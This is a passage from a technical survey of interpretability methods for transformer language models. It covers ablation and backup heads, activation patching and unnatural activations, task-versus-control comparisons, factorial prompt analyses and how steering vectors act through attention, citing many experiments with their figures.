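| Either head is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Testing only by removal would miss both heads in the first row, while testing only by restoration would miss both heads in the second row. Word assembly shows a mild form of the second pattern. Patching one head closed 17% of the gap and patching two others together closed 7%, but patching all three closed 39%.

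The repeated-names circuit follows the first pattern. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the margin between the names fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads replaced much of the lost effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later used different prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and found that removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

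Their remedy is to test each head twice, once in the normal model and once with the known heads already removed. If $E(u)$ is the size of the effect of removing head $u$, and $S$ now stands for the set of known heads, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u)$$

A backup head scores high, while a head that never matters or matters equally in both cases scores zero. The score ranks a random one of the eight documented backups above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the compared scores that use only the normal model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% figure fell to about 40%, so the method doesn't just find heads that react to any damage.

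Backups account for only some of the apparent repair. Some heads lower the answer's score, and they may do so less once the heads they oppose are gone. Normalisation can also enlarge the contributions of the remaining components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these sources of repair after removing ten heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL. The components classed as backup accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits (units of raw output score) of repair.

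Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups don't switch on at all. In their view, these components already push against the signal in the normal model, and removing the signal merely releases them. To test this, they varied the signal gradually in four models that judged statements true or false. They set the activations of one or two important neurons to values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart, and measured how much each later component supported the right answer. A component that switched on would stay at one level until the signal became weak enough. Most instead responded roughly in a straight line:

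$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for the midpoint and -1 for the opposite statement's signal. The constant $b$ is the component's effect at the midpoint, and a negative slope $\gamma$ means the component opposes the signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On the repeated-names task, seven of the ten heads that the method could test fitted the line, and all seven had negative slopes.

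This accounts for much of what looks like backup, though not necessarily all of it, since three of the ten heads didn't fit. Gong and colleagues' results don't show which account is right, because a head's effect can grow after a removal under either one. Under both accounts, a small effect from removing one head is poor evidence that the head is unimportant.

### Activations that never occur naturally

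Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows why zero is a poor replacement for a removed component's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. The midpoint, 4, corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, so 6 corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and 2 to $\lambda = -1$. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, which pushes it past its activation for the false statement instead of removing the signal. An average over other prompts can also be far from the midpoint for an individual pair.

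Wang and colleagues used averages over their control prompts as replacements, which preserve the grammar but remove the identity of the names and the information about repetition. Gao and Gao found that the result can depend on the choice of replacement. They kept a selected set of heads at the question's position, replaced the outputs of all other heads there, and checked whether the model still preferred the right label. With averages from ordinary text, the margin for rare-word labels fell from 1.13 to -0.79 nats, about the same as when they kept a random set of heads (-0.83) or no heads (-0.82). With replacements from matched prompts, a slightly larger set preserved about 60% of the margin, while random sets of similar size preserved far less.

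Matched prompts don't fully solve the problem, because a patch can combine values that each occur naturally into a state that doesn't. If a model's activations only take the values $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, swapping the first entry between them gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the set of natural activations could have, enough such swaps must produce an unnatural state. It also finds that several common intervention methods produce such states.

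An unnatural state may be harmless, or it may produce the expected answer through a part of the network that normal inputs never use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into four models to test whether researchers could notice this. Each pathway stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond when an intervention pushed later activations outside their usual range. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which of 1.4 million interventions had succeeded because of them.

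The distance between a patched vector and the nearest natural one was a poor indicator of whether the patch worked through a hidden pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", the interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural vectors than the others. A better test was to force later neurons back into the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, and check whether the patch still worked. This detected most pathways that gave single neurons unusual values, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

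Methods that search for an effective patch are especially vulnerable to this problem. One such method, distributed alignment search, learns which direction of a vector to swap between runs. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with easily visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, the range test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. When Liu and Chen barred the search in an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, the test flagged about 30% of successes on a verb-agreement task. These rates may be underestimates, since the test often misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

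## Comparing the same layers under a task input and a control input

Interventions overwrite part of a run, which can create activations that never occur naturally. A researcher can instead leave two ordinary runs intact and compare them. The method is to record what a layer adds at one position under a task input, record it again under a control input, and subtract:

$$\Delta u_t = \underbrace{a_t^{\text{task}} - a_t^{\text{control}}}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{m_t^{\text{task}} - m_t^{\text{control}}}_{\text{MLP}}$$

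The attention part splits further by head and source position, or into a pattern change, a value change and a cross term, as in the exact algebra. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) applies the subtraction to worked examples placed before a question. The task input contains the examples, a question and its answer, and the control input omits the examples. The change in a layer's attention output at the question and answer tokens is the examples' effect on that layer.

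### What cancels and what remains

Subtracting the control run's update from the task run's cancels whatever the layer adds in both. This removes a lot of clutter, such as the vector that a head copies from an attention sink regardless of the text. But it also removes any routing that the task depends on and the control leaves unchanged. Suppose the task input is "Lina is red, Niko is blue; Lina is" and the control replaces "red" with "green". The head that brings "Lina" from position 9 to position 10 does the same thing in both runs, so its contribution cancels, even though the model needs it to choose between the colours. To see that head, we would need a control that asks about Niko.

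The attention part of the remaining difference between the two runs can include local content as well as information moved from other positions. Position 10 has the same token in both runs, so any difference there first arrives through attention. Later layers then respond to that difference. In those layers, even a head that attends only to its own position produces a different output in each run, although it moves no information between positions.

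Content shared by both runs can also affect the difference between their outputs. For example, a neuron might output only the part of its input above 1. If the shared content contributes 0.8 and the task adds 0.5, the neuron outputs 0.3 in the task run and 0 in the control run. The difference is 0.3, even though the task's content alone would have produced an output of 0.

### How closely the inputs must match

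*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) gives practical rules for choosing the two inputs. Its method takes the difference between two prompts' residual-stream vectors at the same layer and position, multiplies it by the model's output matrix, and lists the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. In the middle layers of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, an ordinary logit lens shows words like "not" and "more" at the end of both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". When the method is applied to these two prompts, words like "delicious" and "flavor" score highest, and words like "grooming" and "Paw" score lowest.

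The two prompts should have the same length, and their first difference should come several tokens after the start. They should not differ at the first token because its vector is about twenty times as long as the others (941 compared with 45 at layer 8). When Tuomi changed "The" to "the" at the start of the cold-dog prompt only, the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 fell from rank 3 to rank 12. Putting "My grandmother said that" before both prompts raised it to rank 1.

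The two inputs should also have the same token at the position under study. Tuomi compared sentences about someone reading a novel with sentences about someone watching a lecture, which ended in "boring" or "dull". When the last words matched, the difference vector gave words about novels and lectures from the early layers on. When they didn't, the difference vector was up to ten times as long at layer 1, and word endings such as "-ly" and "-ers" dominated its word list until almost the last layers. Matching the tokens matters even more for studying routing than for readability, because different tokens make the vectors differ from the start, so the difference may not have come from another position.

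Whether the two inputs should lead to the same predicted next token depends on the research question. At "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the model predicts "is" after both. The late-layer difference at that position consists of words about places and words about money, so it reflects the relation that the model has moved to that position. At the next token, "is", the predictions diverge, and the difference consists of cities such as Tokyo and currencies such as the yen. A researcher who looked only at "is" could mistake the answer for the information that led to it.

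Quirke recommends a control pair whose prompts have the same answer but require different computations. If patching between them has as large an effect as patching between the main pair, the effect is probably not specific to the computation. The prompts in another pair should require the same computation but be worded differently, to measure how much the wording contributes.

Answer format and difficulty can create differences by themselves. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a cue such as "I think the answer is B". It compared six pretrained models with the assistants trained from them. In chat format, the assistants seemed more easily swayed in four of the six comparisons. But four of the pretrained models hardly ever answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In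 plain text, which both kinds of model can read, the difference disappeared or reversed in three of the four comparisons where the assistants had seemed more easily swayed.

### Following one difference through the layers

Two prompts usually differ in more ways than intended. Tuomi reduces this problem by comparing "hot dog" with five alternatives (cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs) and averaging the differences. All five comparisons contrast food with non-food, while temperature and anger each matter in only some. At the word "dog", averaging raised the best food word from rank 17 to rank 3 in Pythia-1.4B, and from 60 to 20 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A simple classifier trained on other nouns identified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food with near certainty in both models, so a distinction can be present even when no relevant word appears in the readout.

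Tuomi compared Phi-2's attention outputs and MLP outputs separately for "hot dog" and "cold dog". Attention in the first layer moves information about "hot" to the "dog" position. At layer 4, the difference between the two inputs at "dog" has a length of 20.0 in the MLP output and 3.8 in the attention output, and "fried" appears only in the MLP output. At layer 5, one head at "was" puts 91% of its attention on "dog" when "dog" follows "hot" and 74% when it follows "cold", and the head writes food words into the "was" position. Tuomi concludes that attention brings the two words together, the MLP recognises the compound, and attention passes the result on.

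To test this, Tuomi replaced the vector at one position in the hot-dog run with the one from the cold-dog run. Without a patch, food words had a probability of 0.16 as the next token:

| Position replaced | Layer 2 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.00 | 0.02 | not given | 0.13 |
| "was" | 0.16 | not given | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The patches confirm that the information moves from "dog" to "was". Replacing "dog" at layer 8 removed most of the food probability, but it would have done little harm if the transfer had been complete at layer 5. Much of the necessary transfer must therefore happen after layer 8. The readout showed an early transfer, perhaps the first, but the prediction depends more on later transfer.

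Even a large part of a difference may have no effect on the answer. Tuomi built separate directions for edibility, for being a pet and for temperature. At layer 20, the difference between the two prompts had components of 21, -20 and 15 along them. Tuomi then moved the cold-dog prompt's vector towards "hot dog" along these directions and measured the share of food words in the combined probability of food and animal words. Moving it along the edibility direction alone raised this share from 0 to 0.03, and along the pet direction alone to 0.01. Moving it along both raised the share to 0.98. The temperature direction had no effect by itself and added almost nothing to the other two. Subtraction correctly identified the temperature difference between the prompts, but the intervention was needed to find out that it doesn't matter here.

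The individual words in such a readout are not reliable either. Tuomi compared five versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights. For the same four pairs of prompts, their top-ten word lists overlapped by only 8% on average. Yet in all 20 combinations of model and pair, the difference favoured words for the expected concept over words for its opposite.

### Undoing the difference

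A researcher can test whether a component's difference between the two inputs affects the output by replacing its task value with its control value. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this for instructions to avoid a particular word. Resetting the final position's vector to its control value in layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect, because attention in later layers could still bring in information about the instruction from other positions. Resetting it after layer 17 raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 when the model had followed the instruction, but lowered it by up to 0.15 when the model had not, which suggests that in those cases the instruction had made the word more likely. Averaging the difference over both outcomes would partly hide these opposite effects. Resetting a single layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

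A reset also changes whatever else differs between the two runs, including features of the particular example. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) checks for this in prompts where a new definition conflicts with a word's usual meaning. It repeats the patch 50 times per model, using control activations from other items chosen at random. In every model, activations from the matching item restored the normal answer better than the best random patch did.

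In their study of cues, Gupta, Zhang and Jin reset the outputs of eight heads at the answer position to the values they had without the cue. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in a test set, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8%. Some of the important heads attended strongly to the letter of the suggested option. But that letter also appears in the list of options, and Gupta and colleagues point out that a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose it. In that case, the changed answer would cause the difference in attention rather than result from it.

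Gupta and colleagues also tested attention patterns directly, by comparing two versions of a model on the same prompt instead of one model on two prompts. The versions came from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made the models more sensitive to cues. When each version used the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, its sensitivity to suggested answers moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. In one model, some random sets of six layers had as large an effect, but these included a layer with an important head. When they excluded that layer and the other suspected ones, none of 20 random sets per model closed 30% of the gap. The training stage therefore acted largely by changing which positions the heads attended to, although not necessarily only in the six layers they first chose.

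### Changing two facts independently

A single pair of prompts can't show whether the effect of one fact depends on another. For this, Shu used groups of four prompts. Let $a$ be 1 if Lina is blue and -1 if she is red, and let $b$ be the same for Niko. The question always concerns the same person. Any activation $h$ over the four prompts can then be written as

$$h_{ab} = \mu + aA + bB + ab\,I$$

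where $\mu$ is the average, $A$ and $B$ are the effects of the two colours, and $I$ is their interaction. Suppose an activation has the value 5 when the colours match and 1 when they differ. Then $\mu = 3$, $I = 2$, and $A$ and $B$ are zero, because neither colour has an effect when averaged over the other.

Shu measured the attention output at the name in the question and calculated the interaction's share of the squared lengths:

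$$\eta_I = \frac{\lVert I\rVert^2}{\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2+\lVert I\rVert^2}$$

| Model | Shallow layer | Middle layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9% | 49% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% | 82% | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 65% | 42% |

In prompts about whether nouns were singular or plural, the share stayed below 10% in the sampled layers. Shu concludes that the middle layers represent a relation between the two facts, namely whether the colours match. This is not enough to answer the question, because $ab = -1$ both when Lina is red and Niko is blue and when Lina is blue and Niko is red.

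Another, simpler explanation for much of the interaction is word repetition. When the colours match, the same colour word appears twice, and some heads respond to repeated words regardless of meaning. One of Shu's controls used different words for the same category, such as "crimson" and "cherry" for red. The interaction share was then 6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 8% in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 48% and 56% for prompts of equal length that repeated a word. A direction learned from the original prompts still separated matching from differing categories in 58% and 64% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. So a more abstract relation probably exists in these models, but most of the interaction depends on the same word appearing twice.

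The interaction doesn't depend much on whether the question asks about the attribute. In prompts that gave each person both a colour and a shape, the interaction share in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 59% for both the attribute asked about and the other one. Attention evidently brings in information that isn't needed to answer the question.

### A shared direction with opposite effects

To find out how much of this depends on whom the question is about, Shu added a third factor, $r$, which is 1 for a question about Lina and -1 for one about Niko. This gives eight conditions and three more interactions:

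$$h_{abr} = \mu + aA + bB + rR + ab\,I_{AB} + ar\,I_{AR} + br\,I_{BR} + abr\,I_{ABR}$$

$I_{AB}$ is the part of the colour interaction that is the same for both questions, and $I_{ABR}$ is the part that reverses. At the middle layers, $I_{AB}$ accounted for 82% to 94% of their combined squared length. Shu then fitted one direction to $I_{AB}$ from 128 groups of prompts. For names absent from those groups, this direction captured 80% to 89% of the squared length of $I_{AB}$. The colours and sentence templates were the same, so the result shows that the direction carries over to new names, but doesn't show whether it carries over to new colours or wording.

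These percentages leave out most of the variation between the eight conditions. When all seven terms are counted, $I_{AB}$ makes up 29% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12% in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.4% in GPT-2. The largest term is $R$, the effect of which person the question is about, at 54%, 80% and 99% respectively. The measured position holds the name from the question, so the conditions differ in their current token, which Tuomi's rules are meant to prevent. A component can account for most of one comparison and almost none of another because the comparisons vary different things.

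An edit along the shared direction can affect the answer even though the direction doesn't encode which colour is right. In Shu's experiment, the edit added a vector along this direction when the colours matched and subtracted it when they differed. Only prompts with different colours require a choice between them, so all of those prompts received the same edit. Suppose the edit raises the score of "blue" relative to "red" by 0.3 when "blue" is right, but by 0.1 when "red" is right. The margin of the right answer changes by +0.3 and -0.1, an average gain of 0.1. Swapping the two numbers gives an average loss of 0.1, and equal numbers give an average of zero. The sign of the average depends entirely on how the rest of the network responds to the edit when each colour is right.

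This explains how the same vector could have opposite effects in two prompt formats. One format stated the facts directly, as in "Rachel is orange. Simon is purple." The other defined a code in which, for example, "crimson" meant red and "denim" meant blue, then asked for the category. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit raised the margin of the right answer by 0.0030 logits in the first format and lowered it by 0.0022 in the second. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was positive in both formats.

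The effects are tiny, and random vectors of equal length had larger effects in Qwen2.5-1.5B, raising the margin by 0.0104 and 0.0035. The reversal is still a useful counterexample to the idea that a direction must have one fixed function, but it is not good evidence that the model relies on this direction. The formats also differ in length, wording and answer words, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

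Shu also examined whether attention patterns or values matter more when a colour changes. The method uses the model's derivatives to estimate which change in the input a hidden vector corresponds to. Shu updated either the pattern part or the value part of these derivatives to fit the changed sentence, fed each estimated change back into the model, and compared the model's response with its response to the real change. Updating the pattern part gave a smaller error in GPT-2 (by 0.071) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (by 0.010), on a scale where predicting no response has an error of 1. Updating the value part gave a smaller error in Llama-3.2-1B (by 0.017), but almost all of that advantage came from one of two sentence layouts (0.032 compared with 0.001). The difference between models may therefore be partly due to sentence layout.

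### Five instructions for one passage

Shu's prompts change the facts, so the model has different information to route. To study the effect of the task alone, Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, kept the context the same and changed only the instruction after it. The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, has 64 layers. Every fourth layer uses standard attention, and the other 48 use linear attention.

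Each prompt starts with a table that assigns symbols to four languages, followed by three sentences in one of them. In one example the passage is Japanese, and the table assigns K to Japanese and V to Swedish. One of five instructions follows:

| Condition | Instruction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Write the next sentence | The next sentence |
| Report | Name the language of the passage | Japanese |
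| Task | Give the symbol for the language of the passage | K |
| Control | Say whether the passage contains a question mark | No |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish and give its symbol | V |

The task requires the model to identify the language and look up its symbol, while the control can be answered without knowing the language. The model was right in 94.0% of cases in both conditions, so unequal accuracy can't explain a difference between them. The match is imperfect because the control is a yes-or-no question and the task offers four choices. Correcting for guessing gives scores of 0.88 for the control and 0.92 for the task.

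Mazaheri used the Jacobian lens, which reads out words that a vector tends to promote, to measure how highly the name of the passage's language ranked at the end of the prompt. The name ranked higher under the task than under the control, and higher than under the supplied condition, in which the model looks up a symbol without having to identify the language. The second result also held in three other models. However, information about the language was present under every instruction. A single linear classifier identified which of 20 languages the passage was in for 58% of control prompts and up to 81% of prompts in the other conditions, compared with 9% for shuffled labels. The task therefore affected how well the lens could read the language more than whether the vector contained it.

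The table of symbols appears in every condition so that the word "Japanese" is in both the task prompt and the control. When Mazaheri included the table only where the model had to use it, this inflated the difference in the lens score by 26%, from 0.089 to 0.113. The two conditions also no longer matched in accuracy, with 100% in one and 87.5% in the other.

Mazaheri discarded the comparison in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B because that model solved only 42% of the task prompts but 98.5% of the control prompts. This unequal difficulty could have been even more misleading, since the difference between task and control was 0.26, nearly three times as large as in the main experiment.

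### When attention brings in the language

To locate the transfer, Mazaheri took activations from a run on a passage in another language (the donor), patched them into the end of the prompt, and measured how much the donor's language rose in the lens. This requires choosing which layer to patch and which to read. If the reading layer is always near the end, an early patch passes through many more layers than a late one, so a small effect may only mean that later layers overwrote the patch. Mazaheri therefore read the result three to five layers after each patch, and tested separately whether the effect lasted through later layers.

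The choice of score mattered just as much. Let $n$ be the number of vocabulary tokens that rank above the name of the language. The two main scores were

$$R = 1 - \frac{n}{|V|-1},\qquad L = -\log_{10}(1+n)$$

where $|V|$, the size of the vocabulary, is 248,320. Moving from place 10,001 to place 5,001 raises $R$ by 0.02 and $L$ by 0.3. Moving from place 26 to first place raises $R$ by only 0.0001 but $L$ by 1.4. The percentile score $R$ saturates, which means that it can hardly register improvements near the top of the list, exactly where the language stands once the model has retrieved it. These are the effects of patching the task run, averaged over four ways of assigning donors:

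| Patched layer | Whole stream, $R$ | Whole stream, $L$ | Attention output, $L$ | MLP output, $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.001 | -0.02 | 0.01 | -0.01 |
| 36 | 0.007 | 0.44 | 0.10 | -0.04 |
| 39 | 0.014 | 1.91 | 1.62 | -0.40 |
| 42 | 0.023 | 1.60 | -0.01 | -0.09 |
| 48 | 0.106 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Layer 48 looks most important when measured by $R$, but the effect measured by $L$ peaks at layer 39, where patching the whole stream has at least 17 times the effect of any patch at the tested layers below 36. The attention output also matters most at layer 39, where patching it alone has 85% of the effect of patching the whole stream. The other components don't necessarily contribute the remaining 15%, because effects in a nonlinear network needn't add up, and the MLP in the same layer has an opposing effect.

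Attention brings far more lens-readable information about the language to the end of the prompt when the instruction requires it. Patching the attention output at layer 39 raised $L$ by 1.610 under the task and by 0.098 under the control, a ratio of about 16.5. The donor's language rose in rank by a factor of about 40 under the task and 1.25 under the control. The passage was in the same place in both conditions, so its location can't explain the difference.

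The ratio is less certain, since it comes from a single assignment of donors. Mazaheri repeated the experiment with four assignments in a second kind of task, about objects that change places. Between 15 and 23 of the 42 components had significant effects under each assignment, but only 14 did under all four. Most of the components whose significance varied were single heads, while whole attention outputs and whole streams gave steadier results. Attention at layers 39 and 48 contributed comparable amounts in this task, so the contributions aren't always concentrated in one layer.

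The survival test always measured the effect at layers 46 to 51. A patch at layer 33 had no effect there, a patch at layer 36 had about half the maximum effect, and patches from layer 39 on had nearly all of it. Mazaheri suggests that after an early patch, later layers read the original passage again and restore its language. That is possible, but the short-distance test also found no effect at layer 33, so there may have been no readable value at that layer to overwrite.

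The experiment also doesn't identify the position from which attention reads the language. Patching the last twelve tokens of the passage transferred almost nothing, probably because the rest of the passage still indicated the original language. Attention at layer 39 might read the passage directly, or it might read a word in the instruction that had already picked up information about the language.

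### A readable difference and a changed answer

To test whether the transferred information determines the answer, Mazaheri used donors with different symbol tables. If the patch transfers only the language, the model should use the table in its own prompt to look up the donor's language and give a symbol that the donor's run would not have produced. Patching the whole stream at layer 39 produced the predicted symbol in 29 of 80 cases, but patching the attention output did so in only one.

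The lens did not show this gap. Patches of the whole stream, the attention output and a single head changed $L$ by amounts within 12% of one another. But the stream patch raised the score of the predicted answer relative to the other wrong answers by 2.56, while the other two raised it by only 0.35 to 0.44. So the 85% figure applies to what can be read through the lens, and attention's share of the effect on the answer was much smaller.

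Replacing more components didn't match the effect of replacing the whole stream. Mazaheri replaced the attention and MLP outputs of all seven layers from 36 to 42, at the last twelve positions. The predicted answer was only 2.5 percentage points more frequent than the average other wrong answer, a lead that could be due to chance. Replacing the whole stream at layer 42 gave a lead of 42.5 points. The stream leaving layer 42 is the stream entering layer 36 plus those fourteen outputs, so the difference must come from the donor's stream before layer 36. Yet patching the stream at layer 33 had no effect on the answer. The model may need the earlier stream and the later outputs to come from the same run, in which case no comparison of single layers would find the whole route to the answer.

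## What steering vectors reveal about routing

Steering replaces the patch with a fixed vector, which an experimenter computes in advance and adds to the model's activations on any input. The same vector may make a model translate one word after another. Whether this shows that the model itself sends the instruction to translate along that direction depends on how the experimenter made the vector, how attention processes it, and how large it is compared with the changes that occur naturally.

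### Three ways to make a steering vector

The most common method takes two sets of inputs, one with a property and one without it, and subtracts their average activations at one layer and position:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{\text{task}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{\text{control}}$$

For matched pairs, the steering vector is the average of the task-minus-control differences. Averaging removes whatever changes direction from pair to pair. Suppose the difference at the last position is $(2,1)$ when the answer is in the first clause and $(2,-1)$ when it is in the second. If both cases are equally common, the average is $(2,0)$. It keeps the first entry, which might represent the instruction to look for a colour, but loses the second, which indicates where to look.

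In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) made a vector for truthfulness by averaging the differences between paired multiple-choice prompts, one ending in the right letter and the other in the wrong one. Much of the difference within any single pair must come from the letters themselves. But the right answer was A or B at random, so averaging tends to cancel the effect of the letters and leave the effect of their correctness. Averaging can't remove a difference that recurs in every pair, such as a word that appears only in the task inputs. It also doesn't separate routing from local processing.

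Function vectors come closer to isolating routed content, because they consist only of attention outputs. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of word pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word to complete in the same way. They then

1. averaged each head's output at the last token over many such prompts;
2. shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task;
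3. inserted each head's average into the shuffled prompts, one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose;
4. added up the averages of the heads with the largest effects across all tasks.

The ten heads used in GPT-J mostly attended to the answers in the examples. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks when the sum is added to the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. It covers only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

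| Model | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with the average residual-stream vector | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The function vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Given a sentence asking what a word usually means, GPT-J produced the word's opposite within five tokens in 67.7% of cases with the vector, compared with 0.3% without it.

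Todd and colleagues use the shuffled prompts as a control when choosing the heads, but they don't subtract the heads' outputs on those prompts. A function vector therefore still contains whatever these heads write for any list of word pairs, along with the part specific to the task.

The third method needs no contrasting inputs. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) start with a vector of zeros and train it with reinforcement learning so that the model solves more mathematics problems, while keeping the model's weights unchanged. This training finds a direction that improves the reward, whether or not the untrained model used it.

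### What attention does with a constant vector

If we ignore normalisation, three results describe how adding the same vector at every position affects a single attention head.

First, suppose the attention pattern stays fixed and every source vector gains a constant $c$. Because the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_s A_{ts} W_{OV}(x_s + c) = \sum_s A_{ts} W_{OV}\,x_s + W_{OV}\,c$$

The head adds $W_{OV}c$ to its output whatever its attention pattern is. If it gives 90% of its attention to other positions, the exact split assigns 90% of this vector to them and counts that share as routing. But the vector contains no information about those positions, and the head would have added the same vector if it had attended only to its own position.

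Second, a constant added to every key has no effect on the pattern. Each score at position $t$ rises by $q_t\cdot c/\sqrt{d}$, and the softmax cancels this shared amount:

$$\frac{\exp\big(q_t\cdot(k_s+c)/\sqrt d\big)}{\sum_r \exp\big(q_t\cdot(k_r+c)/\sqrt d\big)} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d)}{\sum_r \exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)} = A_{ts}$$

Third, a vector $r$ added to the query changes the ratio between two attention weights by a factor that depends on the difference between their keys:

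$$\frac{A'_{ti}}{A'_{tj}} = \frac{A_{ti}}{A_{tj}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r\cdot(k_i-k_j)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

If all keys have the same component along $r$, the attention weights don't change. In the earlier example, "red" receives 84% of a head's attention and "blue" receives 4%. If $r$ raises only the score of "blue", by 3, each receives 47%.

Torop and colleagues prove all three results. They also show that a constant added to the whole input of attention is equivalent to steering the queries and values with the same strength. To see why, we can expand the score:

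$$(x_t+c)^\top W_{QK}(x_s+c) = x_t^\top W_{QK}x_s + c^\top W_{QK}x_s + \underbrace{(x_t+c)^\top W_{QK}c}_{\text{same for every } s}$$

The last term cancels in the softmax, so a constant can redirect attention only through $c^\top W_{QK}x_s$. This term is large for sources whose keys align with what $c$ adds to the query.

In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, the second result holds exactly only for a constant added to the keys after the rotation, because one added before it affects near and distant sources differently. The first result doesn't apply to a function vector, because the experimenter adds it only at the last position. At that position, a head in a later layer copies only $A_{tt}W_{OV}c$ from the vector, which is small if the head attends mostly to other positions.

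A shift also changes as it moves through the layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues compared the shift at each token with the average shift. The cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection, but fell to about 0.3 in more distant layers. The algebra therefore describes the layers just after an injection well, but is less accurate for later ones.

### Value effects that don't depend on where a head reads

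Some steering involves no routing. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for the output of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's last layer, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 14.3% to 29.4%. No attention layer follows, so the vector can only change which word the model picks. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, produced about three quarters of the gain.

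A vector trained one layer earlier, with one layer of attention still ahead of it, did better, at 36.9%. Sinii and colleagues traced its effect by adding it to only some parts of that next layer. When they added it after attention, just before the MLP, over half the gain remained. Adding it to the queries or keys of any single head changed little, but adding it to the values of one particular head closed the remaining gap.

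The result for keys was almost inevitable, because a constant added to all of a head's keys can change its attention pattern only through the rotation that encodes position. The result for queries is more informative, although testing one head at a time could miss a joint effect of several heads. The head that worked through its values adds the same vector wherever it attends, so this "value path" is a constant input to the MLP. A vector trained directly at the point after attention did as well as the original.

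The results for Llama-3.1-8B were less clear. About 70% of the gain remained when the vector bypassed attention, but no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained at a point after attention in the layer again matched the original, so the gain did not require acting through attention, whether or not the original vector did.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested all layers together. They used a mean-difference vector that affects whether a model declines a request, and blocked one part of its effect at a time. To freeze the attention patterns, they ran the model without steering before each new token, saved the patterns, and imposed them on the steered run. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution, to the values in one test and to the MLP inputs in the other. The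 table covers three models with two sets of prompts each.

| Blocked effect | Average loss of steering | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention patterns | 8.8% | 3–15% |
| All changes in values | 64.0% | 47–96% |
| Direct contribution to the values | 47.0% | 17–86% |
| Direct contribution to the MLP inputs | 45.2% | 23–76% |

The losses add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap. Removing only the steering vector's direct contribution to the values causes nearly three quarters as much loss as freezing the values entirely. Apart from scaling by normalisation, this contribution is the constant $W_{OV}c$, which is the same wherever a head reads. Most of the value effect therefore doesn't depend on moving information from particular positions.

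The small loss from freezing patterns may also understate how much steering affects attention. The saved patterns come from a run without steering, but that run's input includes the words the steered model has already written. If steering changed an early word and that word redirected attention, the frozen patterns would include that redirection. Cheng and colleagues also studied only one behaviour and warn that their findings may be specific to it.

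### Steering that works by redirecting attention

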